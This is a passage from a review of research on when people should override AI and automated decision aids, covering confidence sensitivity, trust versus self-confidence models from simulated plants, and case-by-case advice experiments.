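However, the AUC alone does not determine the gain. For example, a person who is certain, and right, in 40% of cases and guesses in the rest is right 70% of the time and has an AUC of 0.79. If they override the 90% accurate aid only when certain, they correct 40 of its errors in 1,000 cases and introduce no new ones, for a final accuracy of 94%. If their confidence instead followed bell curves with the same AUC, overriding would add only 0.8 percentage points. The gain over a strong aid depends on how often a person can be nearly certain and right, which the AUC can hide because it averages over all levels of confidence.

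An AUC of 0.79 is also the highest possible for someone who is right 70% of the time on two-choice questions and changes any answer they believe is probably wrong. The separations of 2 and 3 in the table therefore require information that the person did not use in their first answer. A radiologist could get this information by looking at the scan again after learning that the software flagged a clot.

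### Too confident or unable to tell

Two hypothetical users, Clara and David, each judge 1,000 cases with the aid, which is right 90% of the time. On their own, each is right 70% of the time. Clara's confidence has a separation of 2, but she overrides too readily, whenever her confidence is more than 0.3 standard deviations above the average for her wrong answers. David's confidence has a separation of 0, and he overrides in 38% of disagreements.

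| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 2 | 0 |
| Beneficial overrides | 67 | 27 |
| Harmful overrides | 103 | 103 |
| Final accuracy | 86.4% | 82.4% |
| Best accuracy with a different threshold | 93.1% | 90.0% |

Clara and David each make 103 harmful overrides and do worse than the aid alone, but they need different remedies. Clara could reach 93.1% accuracy by overriding only when she is more confident. Making David less confident would also improve his accuracy, but he could at best match the aid, by never overriding it. A person's sensitivity determines the largest possible gain from overriding, and their bias affects how much of that gain they achieve.

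Bias in self-confidence harms accuracy when a person's threshold for overriding the aid doesn't correct for it. Suppose an overconfident person is right 75% of the time when they say they are 95% sure. If they take the 95% literally, they will too often override an aid that is right 90% of the time. If they have learned to override only when they feel 99% sure, their overconfidence may do no harm. High average confidence is a warning sign, but how much evidence the person requires before overriding matters more.

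The two kinds of bias also do unequal harm. If Clara were too cautious and overrode the aid only when her confidence was at least 3 standard deviations above the average for her wrong answers, she would still reach 91.1%. In this model, extra caution can lose her the potential gain of 3.1 points but cannot take her below the aid's 90%, whereas overriding too readily can take her down to 70%. When the person is more accurate than the aid, the greater risk is deferring to it too readily.

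*Beyond AI advice* separates the same two causes by treating advice-taking as a detection task. One is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and the other is how much they lean toward accepting or rejecting it. In its model, leaning toward acceptance works better when the AI is more accurate than the person. Even people who are poor at telling right advice from wrong can then do well, because they gain more from the good advice than they lose from the bad.

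An experiment in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) suggests what happens when people learn about their own bias. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. One group of 46 people learned about themselves and the advisers only from feedback after each trial. They were 69% confident on average and 46% accurate, a gap of 23 points. Another group of 43 also saw figures for their own accuracy and average confidence. They were 63% confident and 47% accurate, a gap of 16 points. But the correlation between confidence and accuracy was practically the same in the two groups (0.23 and 0.22), and overall, the second group's use of advice was no closer to an ideal Bayesian model's. This fits the theory, but it is not a clean test because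 the second group was still overconfident.

### Shared errors and shared difficulties

The calculations so far assume that the person and the aid make independent errors. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the person has fewer of the aid's mistakes to correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, the number of cases in 1,000 where only the person is right falls from 70 to 29, while the number where only the aid is right falls from 270 to 229. The required ratio doubles to about 8, and the best accuracy for someone with a separation of 2 drops from 93.1% to 90.9%. At a correlation of 0.51, the highest possible for this pair, the person makes every mistake the aid makes, so no override can help. Even if the two never erred on the same case, the aid would be right three times as often as the person when they disagreed.

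Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when a person's errors correlate with an aid's, a larger share of their disagreements are cases where neither has strong evidence. The person's confidence may then distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones well overall but poorly when they disagree with the aid.

The radiologist example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the aid is still right 90% of the time overall, but it too is less accurate on the murky scans.

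| | 500 clear scans | 500 murky scans |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Aid's accuracy | 98% | 82% |
| Only the radiologist is right | 9 scans | 45 scans |
| Only the aid is right | 49 scans | 205 scans |

The radiologist's confidence still has an AUC of 0.74 over all 1,000 scans, but among the disagreements alone its AUC is 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Overriding the aid on clear scans, where the radiologist feels sure, now corrects nine errors and introduces 49, so accuracy falls to 86%. The aid is rarely wrong on clear scans, and when the two disagree there, the radiologist is usually wrong.

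If the aid instead has 82% accuracy on the scans that the radiologist finds clear and 98% on the murky ones, the same policy corrects 81 errors and introduces 41, which raises accuracy to 94%. The radiologist's skill, confidence and AUC are the same in both examples, as is the aid's overall accuracy, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from whether the aid makes most of its errors on the clear scans or the murky ones.

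People are more confident when a task is easier. Zonca and colleagues found that participants were more confident and more accurate when a larger share of the dots moved together. Whether this helps them override well therefore depends on which trials the aid tends to get wrong. To predict the value of overrides, an experimenter should measure how well people's confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their errors on the trials where they disagree with the aid, because a general test of self-knowledge may give the wrong answer.

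### When the aid also reports its confidence

Many aids report a confidence level with each recommendation. Someone whose own confidence never varies can still choose their overrides well, by overriding when the aid's confidence is low. In the simplest version of Li and Steyvers' model of this situation, the person has the same probability *p* of being right in every case and knows it. The aid's accuracy is *a*, and *d* is now the separation between the aid's confidence when it is right and when it is wrong.

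The aid's probability of being right rises with its stated confidence. This probability equals the person's own, *p*, at some level of confidence, called the switch point. The person keeps their own answer when the aid's stated confidence is below the switch point and accepts the aid's answer when it is above. The stated confidence need not be accurate, as long as the person knows how often the aid is right at each level. If the aid is right only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%, a person who is right 70% of the time should override it at that level.

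Li and Steyvers then derive the accuracy of the final answers:

Combined accuracy = *p* × [*a* × Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*) × Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a* × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

where *r* = [logit(*p*) − logit(*a*)]/*d* − *d*/2, and logit(*x*) = ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)].

Φ(*r*) is the share of the aid's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first part of the formula covers cases where the person relies on their own answer, and the second covers cases where they accept a right answer from the aid.

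According to the formula, a less accurate aid can lead to higher combined accuracy. For a person who is right 70% of the time, an aid with 85% accuracy and uninformative confidence gives a combined accuracy of 85%, while an aid with 80% accuracy and a separation of 2 gives 88%. Li and Steyvers call such reversals inversion scenarios. They do not occur when the person is only guessing, because that person should always accept the aid's answer. Li and Steyvers find the same pattern when they extend the model to people whose confidence varies from case to case.

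They tested the prediction with 110 people recruited online, who watched three-second animations of falling dots and judged which of four colors was most common. Each participant completed 100 trials with one of five aids. On each trial, they answered, rated their confidence, saw the aid's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They learned the correct answer at the end, so they could find out how far to trust the aid's confidence. The last column of the table shows the formula's result, using each group's accuracy before advice as *p*.

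| Aid | Aid's accuracy | Aid's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| B | 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| C | 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| D | 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| E | 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four aids with equal accuracy, people did better when the aid's confidence was more informative. Aid E was less accurate than the participants, yet people who used it outperformed those who used A, B or C. The formula's predictions are within four points of every group's result, even though it doesn't account for variation in people's own confidence.

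The inversion in this experiment depended on an extreme case. The aid's confidence had an AUC of 0.99, so it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and participants could keep the good answers and replace the bad ones. Li and Steyvers surveyed real language models and image classifiers and found that more accurate models usually also had more informative confidence, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.90 in the two datasets they plotted. A buyer comparing two real products will therefore not often face a clear choice between accuracy and sensitivity. The theoretical model also assumes an ideal user who knows exactly how to read both the aid's confidence and their own, so Li and Steyvers treat its results as an upper bound.

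### What pairs of people show

Two people who disagree face much the same problem as a person who disagrees with an aid. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) asked pairs of participants which of two brief displays contained a faint target. Each person answered alone, and pairs who disagreed talked until they reached a joint answer. Bahrami and colleagues compared the results with four accounts of what the partners might tell each other. In the formulas, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the partners' visual sensitivities, which measure how well each can see the target.

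| What the partners share | Predicted sensitivity of the pair |
|---|---|
| Only their answers, with disagreements settled by a coin flip | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 |
| Only their answers, with feedback showing who is better | The larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂ |
| Their confidence in each case | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 |
| Their full visual impression and how reliable it is | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) |

In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar visual sensitivity outperformed their better member, which ruled out the first two accounts. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. The pairs then did no better than their better member, and most pairs did worse when one partner's sensitivity was less than about 40% of the other's. Of the two remaining accounts, only the one based on sharing confidence predicts such a loss. Its formula predicts a benefit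 only if the weaker partner's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger partner's.

The loss arises because each partner judges confidence by their own standards. The formula for sharing confidence follows if each partner reports the strength of their impression relative to their own visual noise, and the pair weights the two reports equally. A weak observer's "fairly sure" then counts as much as a strong observer's, although it should count for less. If the partners could fully share their impressions, there would never be a loss, because they could give the weaker partner's evidence less weight.

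By this standard, the aid with 90% accuracy and the person with 70% accuracy are barely suited to working together. If all cases are equally hard, their d′ values are about 2.56 and 1.05, a ratio of 41%, the point where sharing confidence stops helping. Even combining their evidence perfectly would give only 91.7% accuracy.

Two further experiments tested which information the pairs needed. In the first, partners in 14 pairs could see each other's answers but not discuss them, and one partner, chosen at random, settled each disagreement. That partner was much like a person whose aid gives only a recommendation. These pairs did no better than their better member, even though they received feedback on every trial. In the second, 11 other pairs could talk but received no feedback, and they still benefited. The experiments were small and used a single visual task, but they suggest that it is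 hard for people to use their own confidence well without knowing how sure the other side is.

Koriat's *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012) showed that the benefit does not require conversation. Participants answered alone and rated their confidence. Koriat then paired them without having them interact, adjusted their ratings to remove differences in general confidence, and took the more confident partner's answer to each question. On the visual task that Bahrami and colleagues had used, the answers chosen this way were more accurate than the better partner's in 18 of 19 pairs. In two other tasks, comparing the lengths of lines and the areas of shapes, Koriat deliberately included questions that most people get wrong.

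| Task | Better partner | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint target | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines, majority right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, majority wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, majority right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, majority wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

On questions that mislead most people, the more confident answer was less likely to be correct. Koriat's explanation is that people draw on a sample of the clues that come to mind and feel confident when those clues agree. Since people with similar experience draw on similar clues, they are more confident when they choose the popular answer, which is usually but not always correct. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be surer than someone who correctly says Canberra.

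*H* can therefore be smaller than *F* for overrides on a whole class of questions. No confidence threshold would then make overriding worthwhile, and overriding would do the most harm when the person felt surest. The average AUC can still be good, because ordinary questions outnumber misleading ones in most tests. An aid that does not share the common illusion would be especially valuable on the misleading questions, but people would also be more inclined to overrule it there.

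Discussing answers does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat (2015) had real pairs discuss their answers on a line-length task and a geography quiz. On the misleading questions, discussion lowered accuracy further than choosing the more confident answer would have, and it left people more confident in their mistakes. Koriat notes a possible exception for reasoning problems, where other researchers have found that a good argument can persuade people to adopt the right answer however confident they were in the wrong one. An aid that could prove its answer might therefore correct confident mistakes that an aid merely stating a different answer might not.

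Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, apply the findings on pairs to AI. They argue that an aid should report both how sure it is in each case and its metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well its confidence has separated its right answers from its wrong ones in the past. They reason that sharing confidence helped the human pairs but can help only when the confidence is informative. They cite work by Pescetelli and colleagues in which pairs with higher average metacognitive sensitivity gained more from working together. Without knowing an aid's metacognitive sensitivity, a doctor told that it is 90% sure of a cancer diagnosis can't know whether that confidence is informative. Lee and colleagues recognize that a meta-d′ of 3.2 would mean little to most users, so they suggest a display like a thermometer or a few minutes of practice with a sensitive aid and an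 insensitive one.

The second group in Zonca and colleagues' experiment received much of what Lee and colleagues propose. Before working with each adviser, participants saw its accuracy, its average confidence and a chart of its confidence when right and when wrong. They could reliably tell the most sensitive adviser from the least sensitive one, which participants who had only feedback could not do. With the most sensitive adviser, accuracy rose by 15 points in the informed group and 11 in the feedback-only group. The informed group was still six points less accurate than the Bayesian model given the same information, mainly because people gave too little weight to the adviser's confidence compared with their own.

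## Simulated plants and vehicles: trust weighed against self-confidence

Operators of plants and vehicles choose whether to run a pump or steer manually for the next few minutes, or to leave the task to an automatic controller. According to an influential account, based on experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994, operators use the controller while their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence in manual control, and take over when their self-confidence is greater.

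### Lee and Moray's pasteurization plant

Much of the evidence comes from simulated pasteurization plants, such as the one Jieun Lee (2020) describes in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat, cooler milk returns to be heated again, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator adjusts the flow and heat to produce as much pasteurized milk as possible, and can either set the pump by hand or let an automatic controller match it to the incoming milk.

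Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each with an automatic and a manual setting. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, the researchers introduced faults that made a pump respond inaccurately. Trust grew slowly while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after each fault.

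Lee and Moray then built a time-series model, which predicts each trust rating from the previous rating and from events in the plant. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce the equation. With the products multiplied out and rounded, it is:

Trust = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault + 0.30 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance

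"Previous" means the trial before. Performance is a percentage of the best possible result. The fault term runs from 1, when the pump deviates from its setting by 15%, to 4, when it deviates by 35%. Including more than one previous trial did not improve the fit.

If performance stays at 80% throughout, trust settles at 9.1. A single fault of the largest size lowers it to 6.2. Trust recovers to 8.6 on the next trial and regains the rest over several more. If the fault is permanent, trust sinks gradually to about 5.0. In the experiment, according to Jieun Lee, trust began to recover even while a fault continued, though not to its former level. The equation can produce this recovery if operators learn to work around the fault, because better performance raises trust.

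### From trust to control

Lee and Moray's 1994 model predicts who runs the pump partly from the difference between an operator's ratings of trust and self-confidence:

Automatic use = φ × previous automatic use + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × individual preference + A₃ × random variation

Automatic use is the share of control that the operator gives to the controller, and φ and the three A's are weights. The first term represents inertia, the tendency to carry on as before. Individual preference is an operator's general inclination toward automatic or manual control. Lee and Moray call it "individual bias", but it differs from confidence bias, since a person may like manual control without overrating their skill at it.

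John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments on the plant. In the second, a model of this kind explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. In the third, the model also described operators' choices under different faults, and the individual preferences it estimated corresponded to people's general attitudes toward automation.

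These percentages are for the whole model, so they overstate what the difference between trust and self-confidence explains. If operators rarely touch the switch, its last position predicts the next one very well, whatever they think of the controller. Operators' fixed preferences also account for part of the percentages.

Raeth and Reising adapted the equations to fighter pilots, partly to estimate how much work a cockpit computer could take over during a mission. They assumed that self-confidence equals 100 minus the percentage of danger, and chose the weights themselves. They gave the difference between trust and self-confidence a weight of 0.80 for a simulated experienced pilot and 0.33 for an inexperienced one, who relied mostly on a general attitude to automation. When the aid first failed, the experienced pilot left 29% of the workload to it and the inexperienced pilot left 41%. After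 a second failure, the shares fell to 14% and 34%. No real pilots took part, so these figures show only how the equations behave under the chosen weights.

### Trust, monitoring and habit

In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) ran two experiments on trust in automation with a simulated plant. Operators used automation they trusted and rejected automation they distrusted, and trust and use were highly correlated. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. An operator may therefore take over from an automated controller even when its mistakes are harmless.

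When one function of a component failed, operators also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in separate components or other systems. This is fairly sensible, since parts of the same pump are more likely to fail together.

Operators who trusted the automation monitored it less, and in John Lee's fourth experiment they likewise checked untrusted automation more often. Trust therefore affects what evidence people later have for revising that trust. An operator who rarely looks at a trusted pump may be slow to notice that it has begun to fail.

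Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's experiment and added self-confidence ratings in one version with engineering students. Each participant ran nine plants that combined an accurate or faulty pump with an accurate or faulty display. Two of the 12 students let the plant crash, leaving ten for the analysis. The average trust rating was 87 for the plant with no errors and 71 for the least trusted plant. Self-confidence in running the pump and the heater did not differ detectably between plants.

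The faults hardly changed how much people used the pump's automatic setting. Average use was 30% in the plant with no errors and ranged from 23% to 31% across the nine plants. In the plant with no errors, the standard deviation was 48.3 percentage points, the largest possible for ten people who average 30%. Three people must therefore have left the pump on automatic the whole time, while the other seven never used the automatic setting. In this small group, automatic use varied far more between people than between pumps. Most of the group trusted the error-free pump highly, but the seven may have been even more confident in themselves, or they may simply have preferred manual control.

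The replications also challenged Muir and Moray's description of how trust develops. Muir and Moray had found that faith in an unfamiliar machine best predicted trust at first, then its dependability, and later its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, did not find that faith was the best predictor. In Jieun Lee's experiments, dependability predicted trust best at most stages.

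### Why control sticks and then switches

Lee and Moray's equation describes how much operators use automation but not how they decide to use it. Gao and Lee (2006) model that decision process in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. Decision field theory is a mathematical model in which a person's preference builds up over time until it is strong enough to produce a choice. The theory originally covered single decisions, and Gao and Lee extended it to a series of decisions in which each choice affects what the operator can learn before the next.

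Their model has four stages, which it repeats at every step.

The operator first updates a belief about how capable the automation is. If its performance is visible, the belief moves part of the way toward the truth:

New belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief)/*b*₁

A *b*₁ of 1 represents a perfectly clear display, and larger values represent less informative ones. If the performance is not visible, the belief drifts back toward the operator's initial belief:

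New belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief)/*b*₀

The operator updates a belief about their own manual capability in the same way.

Trust then moves toward the belief about the automation, and self-confidence moves toward the belief about manual control:

New trust = (1 − *s*) × old trust + *s* × belief about the automation + random variation

New self-confidence = (1 − *s*) × old self-confidence + *s* × belief about manual control + random variation

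The smaller *s* is, the more slowly both attitudes change.

Preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence. The operator switches to manual control when preference falls below −θ, and returns to automatic control when it rises above +θ. Between these thresholds, the operator keeps the current form of control.

The following example uses values Gao and Lee chose for one version of their plant (*b*₁ = 2, *s* = 0.5 and θ = 0.27) and omits random variation. The automation's true capability is 1.0 and the operator's is 0.7, which the operator knows. After step 0, a fault lowers the automation's capability to 0.2. After step 4, an engineer repairs it.

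| Step | Belief about the automation | Trust | Trust − self-confidence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.10 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.35 | Switches to manual |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.49 | −0.21 | Manual |
| 7 | 0.91 | 0.78 | +0.08 | Manual |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.97 | +0.27 | Switches to automatic |

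Trust drops below self-confidence at step 2, but the operator does not take over until step 4. After the repair, trust exceeds self-confidence again at step 7, yet the operator keeps manual control until step 11. When trust and self-confidence are nearly equal, the choice between automatic and manual control therefore depends on which one the operator was already using, and the rule that people choose whichever they have more confidence in does not hold.

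The table assumes that the operator can watch the automation while working by hand. If the operator can see the automation's performance only when it is running, trust recovers only as the operator's belief drifts back toward its initial value. With Gao and Lee's *b*₀ of 50, the operator in the example would take about 160 steps after the repair to switch back to the automation. Random variation in the full model would usually make the switch happen sooner. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference in what the operator can see may explain why trust recovered quickly after failures in some experiments but not in Lee and Moray's.

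Operators' self-confidence may also stay misplaced for a long time, because those who leave the automation on get no new evidence of how well they control the system manually.

### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurizer. Each participant completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. Faults affected automatic control on one of the last two days and manual control on the other. The faults grew larger as the trials progressed. Half the participants heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, and the rest heard unrelated noise. Most people used automatic control for either all or none of a trial.

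The researchers simulated 100 operators for each of four conditions, which combined the type of sound with the order of the faults. The model explained between 74% and 79% of the variance in how use of the automation was distributed across operators and trials. Its predictions also correlated with the participants' average ratings, at 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and 0.47 to 0.86 for self-confidence. Gao and Lee attribute the low correlation of 0.47 largely to one participant whose self-confidence collapsed when a fault began.

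These results are less impressive as a test than they look, because the researchers chose some of the model's values by searching for a good fit to the same data. More informative is what happened when they changed one value at a time. For the condition with the 79% fit:

| Change to the model | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| No threshold (θ = 0) | 6% |
| Very high threshold (θ = 0.7) | 4% |
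| Trust and self-confidence equal current beliefs, apart from random variation (*s* = 1) | 77% |
| Perfectly clear display (*b*₁ = 1) | 80% |
| Very unclear display (*b*₁ = 100) | 35% |

Without a threshold for switching, the simulated operators switched back and forth within a trial, which real operators seldom did. With a very high threshold, they never left their initial choice. Removing either the delay in attitudes or the delay in beliefs made almost no difference. The evidence for a threshold is much stronger than the evidence that slow-moving trust keeps people from switching. Operators may stay with the current form of control because switching takes effort or seems risky, even when their opinions have changed.

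Averaged over many simulated trials, the threshold produces a smooth but steep curve:

Probability of automatic control = 100% ÷ [1 + e^(−5.13 × (trust − self-confidence + 0.09))]

In Gao and Lee's model, operators whose trust equals their self-confidence use automatic control 61% of the time, because the model has a built-in preference for automation. They use it 95% of the time when their trust is 0.5 higher than their self-confidence, and 11% of the time when it is 0.5 lower. Lee and Moray's data had a similar shape.

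Self-confidence may lead people to take over, but the ratings in the juice experiment suggest that taking over, which gives people practice, also raises their self-confidence. In the group with informative sounds that had manual faults first, self-confidence fell slightly during those faults, then rose by much more when automation faults led people to control the plant by hand. A correlation between ratings and control cannot separate the two effects.

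### Human partners and drivers

In *The dynamics of trust*, Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) tested whether people treat a machine as they would a colleague. Participants ran a pasteurization plant and could hand the pump over to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. The same controller ran the pump in both conditions. Trust and delegation were related in the same way in both, but less strongly when participants believed the controller was a person.

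According to Lee and See, people working with a human partner were more likely to delegate when they thought others would consider them untrustworthy. This belief did not make people working with automation more likely to delegate. One explanation is that operators feel solely responsible for a plant they run with a machine, but feel they share responsibility with a human partner. If so, trust and self-confidence do not fully explain the choice to delegate, because people also consider who will be held responsible for a failure.

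Yang and colleagues found that trust in an aid depends partly on how well people do without it. Their 75 participants each completed 40 trials, in which they tried to recognize pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an aid, gave a final answer, learned whether it was right and then rated their trust. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant had initially been wrong. A wrong recommendation lowered trust slightly more when the participant had initially been right, though this difference was only marginally significant. Trust ratings therefore already reflect some comparison between the aid and oneself, so subtracting self-confidence from trust, as Lee and Moray's model does, may count part of that comparison twice.

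The difference between a driver's trust in an automated aid and their self-confidence doesn't show whether both are high or both are low. The model therefore predicts the same choice in either case, even though only the driver with high ratings has good options. Lee and See describe research on automated hazard signs in which low trust combined with low self-confidence put drivers in a double bind and increased their workload.

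Drivers may also trust automation without wanting to use it. In Jieun Lee's experiment with a partially automated car, more participants trusted the system as they gained experience, but fewer said they would use it than said they trusted it. Jieun Lee also cites de Vries and colleagues (2003), among others, as evidence that self-confidence helps determine whether people rely on automation.

*The Interplay Between Driver Dynamic Trust and Their Self-Confidence in Monitoring Automation* (2025) concerns how drivers' moment-to-moment trust relates to their confidence in monitoring the automation, which is often their main task in a partly automated car. Confidence in monitoring could have the opposite effect from confidence in driving, since people who feel sure they would notice a failure may be more willing to leave the automation on. Researchers therefore need to specify the task when they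 ask drivers how confident they are.

### Who takes control and who should

Lee and Moray's account predicts who will take control, but not whether taking control will improve the result. That depends on whether the operator performs better than the automation during that period. Trust is the operator's estimate of the automation's performance, self-confidence is the estimate of their own, and either can be wrong.

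Suppose an automatic controller runs for ten hours, scoring 90 points an hour in eight of them and 30 in the other two, when it has a fault. The operator would score 70 in any hour. Leaving the controller on the whole time gives an average of 78. An operator who took over for only the two faulty hours would raise the average to 86. A second operator, who took over an hour late and handed back control an hour late, would average 80, losing three-quarters of the possible gain. A third, whose self-confidence always exceeded their trust, would run the plant by hand for all ten hours and average 70. The account predicts what all three do except for the second operator's delay, which Gao and Lee's threshold would explain.

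The third operator's mistake could come from too much self-confidence, too little trust, or both. Kraus and colleagues (2019) point out in *The more you know* that drivers who distrust a system may keep control even though the system would drive more safely. Lowering self-confidence would correct the choice in either case, but if drivers already judged their own skill accurately, it would offset their low trust by making them underestimate that skill.

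Like confidence in single answers, trust in automation has to be more than right on average. Lee and See distinguish the *calibration* of trust (how well it matches the automation's capability) from its *resolution* (how finely it distinguishes levels of capability). In a plant, self-confidence likewise has to track changes in manual performance over time. Experiments with case-by-case advice can test whether it also separates right from wrong single judgments.

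Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, identify three ways of choosing the wrong form of control. Operators may not realize they have a choice, may misjudge how well manual or automatic control would work, or may knowingly choose the worse option. Better-informed trust and self-confidence would help only with misjudgment.

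We can learn little about such mistakes from the models. In Raeth and Reising's simulation, performance is an input that does not change when the pilot takes over, so the simulation cannot show whether taking over helped. Gao and Lee assume that, with enough time and information, the operator's preference comes to reflect the true difference between automatic and manual capability. They also define manual capability by the faults that experimenters introduced, and give every operator the same capability in a given trial. Their model therefore cannot distinguish a skilled, rightly confident operator from an unskilled, overconfident one.

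None of the plant or driving results described here compares operators' self-confidence with a separate measure of each operator's manual performance. Jieun Lee recorded both self-confidence and production, but production also depends on the automatic controller whenever an operator uses it. For a direct test, every operator would have to run the plant manually in some trials and automatically in others, with the same faults, before being free to choose between the two modes.

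The closest evidence is the experiment mentioned earlier in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did. A difference in skill could not justify that gap. The result does not show whether participants overrated themselves or underrated the automation, or whether people who were better at the task were more confident.

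## Case-by-case experiments: do people override when they are right?

Experiments with case-by-case advice can test separately whether people override more often when they feel sure of themselves and whether those confident overrides are usually right. The plant simulations could not separate these questions. If people feel equally sure of their right and wrong answers, they can override more often when they feel sure and still not usually be right.

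### What predicts an override

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, compared the influence of people's confidence in an aid with that of their confidence in themselves. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022) and *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023) describe the data and the design. A hundred participants each worked on 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, and accepted or rejected it. At puzzle 20, the AI's performance improved for one group and worsened for the other.

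Players' self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, drove their decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. This differs from Lee and Moray's account, in which trust and self-confidence count equally. One possible reason is that a player's certainty about a move can change completely from one puzzle to the next, while their opinion of the AI changes slowly and so explains less of why one decision differs from the next.

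Acting on self-confidence did not protect people from bad advice. Chong and colleagues found that participants often blamed themselves for failures that were not their fault, and so entered a vicious cycle of relying on a poorly performing AI. The study measured self-confidence but did not manipulate it, so experiments that do, such as those of Ma and colleagues, are better evidence of cause.

People seem to treat simpler tools similarly. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research on reminders and study notes in which people weighed their confidence in the tool against their confidence in themselves.

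Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, examined how a person's confidence combines with an aid's. Participants sorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane. The researchers added eight levels of noise to the pictures, so accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to nearly chance (6%). Each participant worked with one of three image classifiers. On average, classifier A was less accurate than people, B was about as accurate and C was more accurate. The display shaded each category according to the probability the classifier gave it. Participants rated their own confidence as low, medium or high, and learned the right answer after every picture.

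In one experiment, 75 people answered alone before they saw the classifier's answer. In another, 60 people saw the picture and the classifier's answer together, with some blocks of unaided pictures in between. The second arrangement hides what people would have answered alone, so Tejeda and colleagues built a statistical model to estimate it. The unaided pictures reveal how skilled each person is and how hard each picture is. Together these give *θ*, the probability that this person would have classified this picture correctly without help. The model assumes that a person who disagrees with the classifier switches to its answer with probability *α*. When the classifier is right:

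Probability of a right final answer = *θ* + (1 − *θ*) × *α*

Suppose people would be right 60% of the time alone on certain pictures, and are right 80% of the time when they see a correct recommendation. They must then be switching to the recommendation in half of the cases where they initially disagree with it. The model estimates a separate *α* for each combination of the person's confidence, the classifier's confidence and the type of classifier.

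The estimated switching rates followed the same pattern as the rates observed directly in the other experiment. People switched more when they were unsure, when the classifier's confidence was high, and when the classifier was more accurate overall. The classifier's confidence mattered here, whereas in the chess experiment, people's confidence in the AI did not. The two results are compatible because the chess players rated their own opinion of the AI, while these participants could see the classifier's confidence about each picture on the screen.

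The model slightly underestimated how much the classifiers helped, and Corentin Boidot of the French naval academy argues that its table of switching rates needs refinement to explain some unexpected results. The experiments also bear on Schoeffer and colleagues' worry that asking people for a first answer distorts their decisions. Tejeda and colleagues found no evidence of a real difference in accuracy, which was 56%, 61% and 65% with the three classifiers when people answered first, and 57%, 62% and 68% when they did not.

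### Overriding in part

When the answer is a number, a person can partly override an aid by moving only some of the way toward its estimate. Love, Gronau and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a moving display (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 2024). Participants saw a recommendation, estimated again and then learned the true figure. The recommendations were accurate at first, became inaccurate for 20 trials and then recovered.

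The table gives average errors in percentage points. The last column is the weight that would minimize the squared error, assuming that the two sides' errors are independent and that people's errors follow a bell curve.

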